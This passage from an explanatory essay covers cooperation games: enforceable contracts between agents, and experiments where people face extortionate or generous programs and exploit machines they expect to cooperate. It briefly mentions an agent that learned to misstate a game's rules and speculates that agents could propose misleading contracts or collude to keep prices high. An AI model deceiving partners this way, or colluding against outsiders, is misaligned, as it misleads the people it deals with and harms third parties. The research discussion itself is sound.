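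A contract also needs a reliable record of what each agent did. Take the two traders from earlier, who can't tell a lost parcel from one that was never sent. Suppose they agree that each will give the other 3 points for every parcel that arrives. With one parcel in ten getting lost, a trader who sends a parcel expects to receive 2.7 points and loses at most 2 by sending it, so the contract still works if a third party records deliveries. But if only the recipient knows whether a parcel arrived, the recipient can keep the 3 points by denying that it did, so the traders again have to judge each other's honesty.

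Apart from GPT-4o, CoopEval's models are newer than gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen-2.5-7B, the main models in the training experiments. But the newest date from late 2025, and more capable models have appeared since. The games are also simple, with a few fixed moves and payoffs known to all players. Tewolde and colleagues leave open how well the rules would work against agents trained specifically for these games. An agent like the one that learned to misstate the rules of Trust-and-Split might also learn to propose misleading contracts. Agents that can make binding agreements could also use them against outsiders, for example to keep prices high.

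Some rules need less enforcement because they only give agents information. In a follow-up experiment that Tewolde describes, researchers told models how similar their decisions tended to be to their partner's. A similar partner gives an agent much the same reason to cooperate as a copy does in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation generally rose with the reported similarity. But scores from arbitrary random controls had about the same effect as scores from meaningful comparisons, and the models tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. A partner that could fake a high score might therefore be able to exploit the models.

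## Experiments with human players

A player earns more by giving in to an extorter that never changes its strategy than by resisting it. People often resist anyway, so extorting them earns less than it would in theory. But many people take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate, which is a problem for anyone designing a kind agent.

### People against extorters

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The game used the standard payoffs, with each point worth 10 cents. The program played one of four strategies, two extortionate and two generous, which Jung and colleagues later adapted to test language models. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program. *Evolutionary instability of selfish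 learning in repeated games*, a later analysis of the data, quotes their instructions, which mentioned only an opponent they would face for many rounds.

A student would have earned the most by cooperating in every round, whichever strategy the program used. The table compares what the programs earned with what they would have earned in a long game against a student who always cooperated.

| Program | Points it earned per round | Its points if the student always cooperated | Student's points in that case |
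|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extorter | 1.92 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Mild extorter | 2.08 | 3.31 | 2.54 |
| Mildly generous | 2.35 | 3 | 3 |
| Strongly generous | 2.37 | 3 | 3 |

Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with extorters and 68% with generous programs. The extorters still outscored the students they played. Judging by average earnings, students made about 1.28 points a round against the strong extorter and 2.80 against the strongly generous program.

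An agent that assumes its partner will give in would choose strong extortion here, expecting 3.73 points a round instead of 3. It would actually earn 1.92, which is 0.45 less than it would have earned by being strongly generous. Such an agent is right about which reply would earn people the most, but it overestimates how exploitable they are because it assumes they will choose that reply.

### Why people held back

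Hilbe and colleagues estimate that a student who lowered their rate of cooperation with the strong extorter by 10 percentage points lost 0.11 points a round and reduced the extorter's payoff by 0.29. They regard withholding cooperation in this way as a form of punishment, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. The choice that earned students the most led to equal payoffs with a generous program but to the most unequal payoffs with an extorter.

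The students may also have failed to discover that cooperating would raise their scores. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that this was the main reason, because the generous strategies were just as complex and rewarded cooperation about as strongly. But the generous programs were easier to learn from. Students cooperated 81% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. This habit leads quickly to full cooperation with a generous program, but to mutual defection with an extorter, which opens by defecting. To escape mutual defection, a student has to accept 0 points for a round, and even then the strong extorter cooperates in the next round only 54% of the time. Simple reciprocity could therefore explain much of the difference, even if the students had no wish to punish.

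Students learned to cooperate more with the generous programs, going from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With extorters, cooperation rose from 30% to 40%, an increase that was not statistically significant, and a third of the students did not cooperate at all in the last ten rounds.

### When extortion did better

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the students in the first experiment had too little time to learn and would have behaved differently if they had known they were playing a program. They had 256 students play the strong extorter or the strongly generous program, and varied both conditions:

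| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Students knew it was a program** | No significant difference | Extorter earned more |
| **Students did not know** | Generous program earned more | Generous program earned more |

In the long games where students knew, the extorter averaged 2.94 points a round, still well short of 3.73, and the generous program averaged 2.26. Students cooperated with the extorter in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. Over the whole game they cooperated about equally with both programs, so the extorter's higher score came from keeping a larger share of the points.

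Time to learn was not enough by itself to make students cooperate with the extorter. When they did not know that they were playing a program, they cooperated less and less over the 500 rounds. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. Another possible reason is that resisting helps only if the extorter might change its strategy, which a person might do but a fixed program can't.

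Extortion between people has succeeded under other conditions. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, it paid when one player could replace partners. Players who used this power to extort averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who did not. Their partners averaged 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. A partner who resists in this game presumably risks being replaced, and so risks losing more than the points from the current round.

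In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) paired students for 49 rounds. In some games, one or both players could win a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10% ahead of their partner. Cooperation fell from 55% without a bonus to 35% with one, and mutual defection rose from 24% of rounds to about 45%. Players whose behavior resembled extortion did not become more cooperative when their partners retaliated. Excluding the bonus, they earned less than the generous players in games that offered no bonus, so extortion was profitable only because of the bonus. An agent whose designers reward it for outscoring its partner could do the same damage even if it correctly judged how exploitable the partner was.

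D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down when they tried. People may still want an extorter to act for them. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, participants in a group dilemma voted for representatives who mainly pursued their own subgroup's success. If principals choose agents this way, two extorters could end up facing each other in the game of Chicken described earlier.

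### How people treat machines they expect to cooperate

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 1,975 participants in the United States. Each participant played one game once and knew whether the other player was a person or a machine. The researchers programmed the machine to cooperate as often as people had in the same position.

The trust game gave the clearest result. The first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. In this and three other games, participants also predicted what their partner would do:

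| Game | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected a machine to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

Participants expected about as much cooperation from machines as from people, so distrust does not explain why they cooperated less with machines. The stag hunt also helps rule out a desire to beat the machine as an explanation. In this game, a player who expects cooperation can outscore the partner by defecting, but only by giving up points. Participants in this game cooperated with machines almost as often as with people, and the difference was not statistically significant.

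In follow-up experiments, the researchers changed how they described the machine. Participants still exploited it in the trust game, even when its points became money for an institution, though the effect was weaker in Chicken. In the last experiment, the partner took a risk that could benefit only the participant. When the partner was a person, 43% of participants returned the favor, compared with 22% when it was a machine. Participants who exploited the machine also felt less guilty than those who exploited a person.

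### Comparisons by country and gender

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 participants in Japan. In the prisoner's dilemma, participants cooperated with people 41% of the time and with machines 42% of the time. As second players in the trust game, they cooperated with people 66% of the time and with machines 56% of the time, but this difference was not statistically significant.

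The evidence that Japanese participants exploited machines less than Americans did is stronger than the evidence that they treated machines and people alike. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of the size observed in Japan between how participants treated machines and people. However, the gap between the countries was statistically significant only in the trust game and when the researchers combined both games. Japanese participants who exploited a machine reported more guilt than Americans who did, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7. This may be why they exploited machines less, but the study shows only a correlation.

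In a British study, a partner's gender label affected cooperation more than whether the partner was labelled human or machine. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) reports that 402 participants each played ten one-round prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner each time. A label identified the partner as a human or a machine, and in eight of the rounds it also gave a gender. A program actually chose every partner's move at random.

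Participants cooperated with supposed humans 51% of the time and with machines 48%, which was not a significant difference. But their reasons for defecting differed. When they defected against a machine, they expected it to cooperate 41% of the time, compared with 30% for a human. They cooperated with 59% of partners labeled female and 40% of those labeled male. Nearly half of the defections against partners labeled female were exploitation, meaning that the participant expected cooperation. For partners labeled male, the figure was 18%, and participants mostly defected because they expected the partner to do the same. These patterns were similar for humans and machines. (The abstract states that participants distrusted machines labeled male more than men, but in the detailed results distrust was most common toward men.)

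### Correct and mistaken beliefs about machines

In a game played once, a machine can't retaliate, so people who exploit it are right to expect no response. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, defection gives them a higher payoff even if they don't believe this. American participants were also roughly right about how likely the machine was to cooperate. In their prisoner's dilemma, 52% expected it to cooperate, and it was programmed to do so about 49% of the time.

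The gender labels led participants to false beliefs about their partners. The shares that Bazazi and colleagues report imply that participants expected cooperation from about 73% of partners labeled female and 40% of those labeled male, though partners with either label chose at random. Acting on this mistake did not lower participants' payoffs in one-round games.

In repeated games, trying to exploit a partner can backfire. The generous program in Wang and colleagues' experiment retaliates often enough that a permanent defector would earn 2.23 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Yet students who knew they were playing a program defected in 28% of the last 100 rounds. Some may have overestimated how often they could defect without retaliation. Others may have wanted to finish ahead of the program, which earns only 0.69 points a round against a permanent defector. Their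 moves alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### What an always-cooperative agent can expect

The trust game gives a rough estimate of how a machine that cooperates unconditionally would fare. A machine that always lets the second player decide earns 70 points if that player cooperates and nothing otherwise. At the American cooperation rate of 34%, it averages about 24 points, less than the 30 it would get by stopping. A prediction based on how Americans treat each other would be about 52. At the Japanese rate of 56%, the machine averages 39, so trusting the second player earns more than stopping. These figures may be too favorable, because the machines in the experiments did not always cooperate, and people might exploit a machine more if they knew it always cooperated.

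Karpus and colleagues similarly warn that people may exploit machines more readily if companies and lawmakers make it known that AI is benevolent by default. In LMU Munich's press release about the study, *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), senior author Ophelia Deroy says that people will use a robot for their own ends if they realize it will be "cooperative no matter what".

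Wang and colleagues' generous program never defected first, but it usually retaliated after a defection. Students who knew it was a program cooperated with it in 51% of the first 100 rounds and 72% of the last 100. The experiment did not include a program that always cooperated, so it can't show how much of this increase was due to retaliation. But such a program would have given students who wanted more points no reason to cooperate.

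One-round games end before exploitation can lead to mutual defection. Karpus and colleagues suggest that this could happen over a longer period if machines learn from their interactions with people to expect less cooperation and offer less in return. People who had correctly judged the early machines to be exploitable would then overestimate how exploitable the later ones are.
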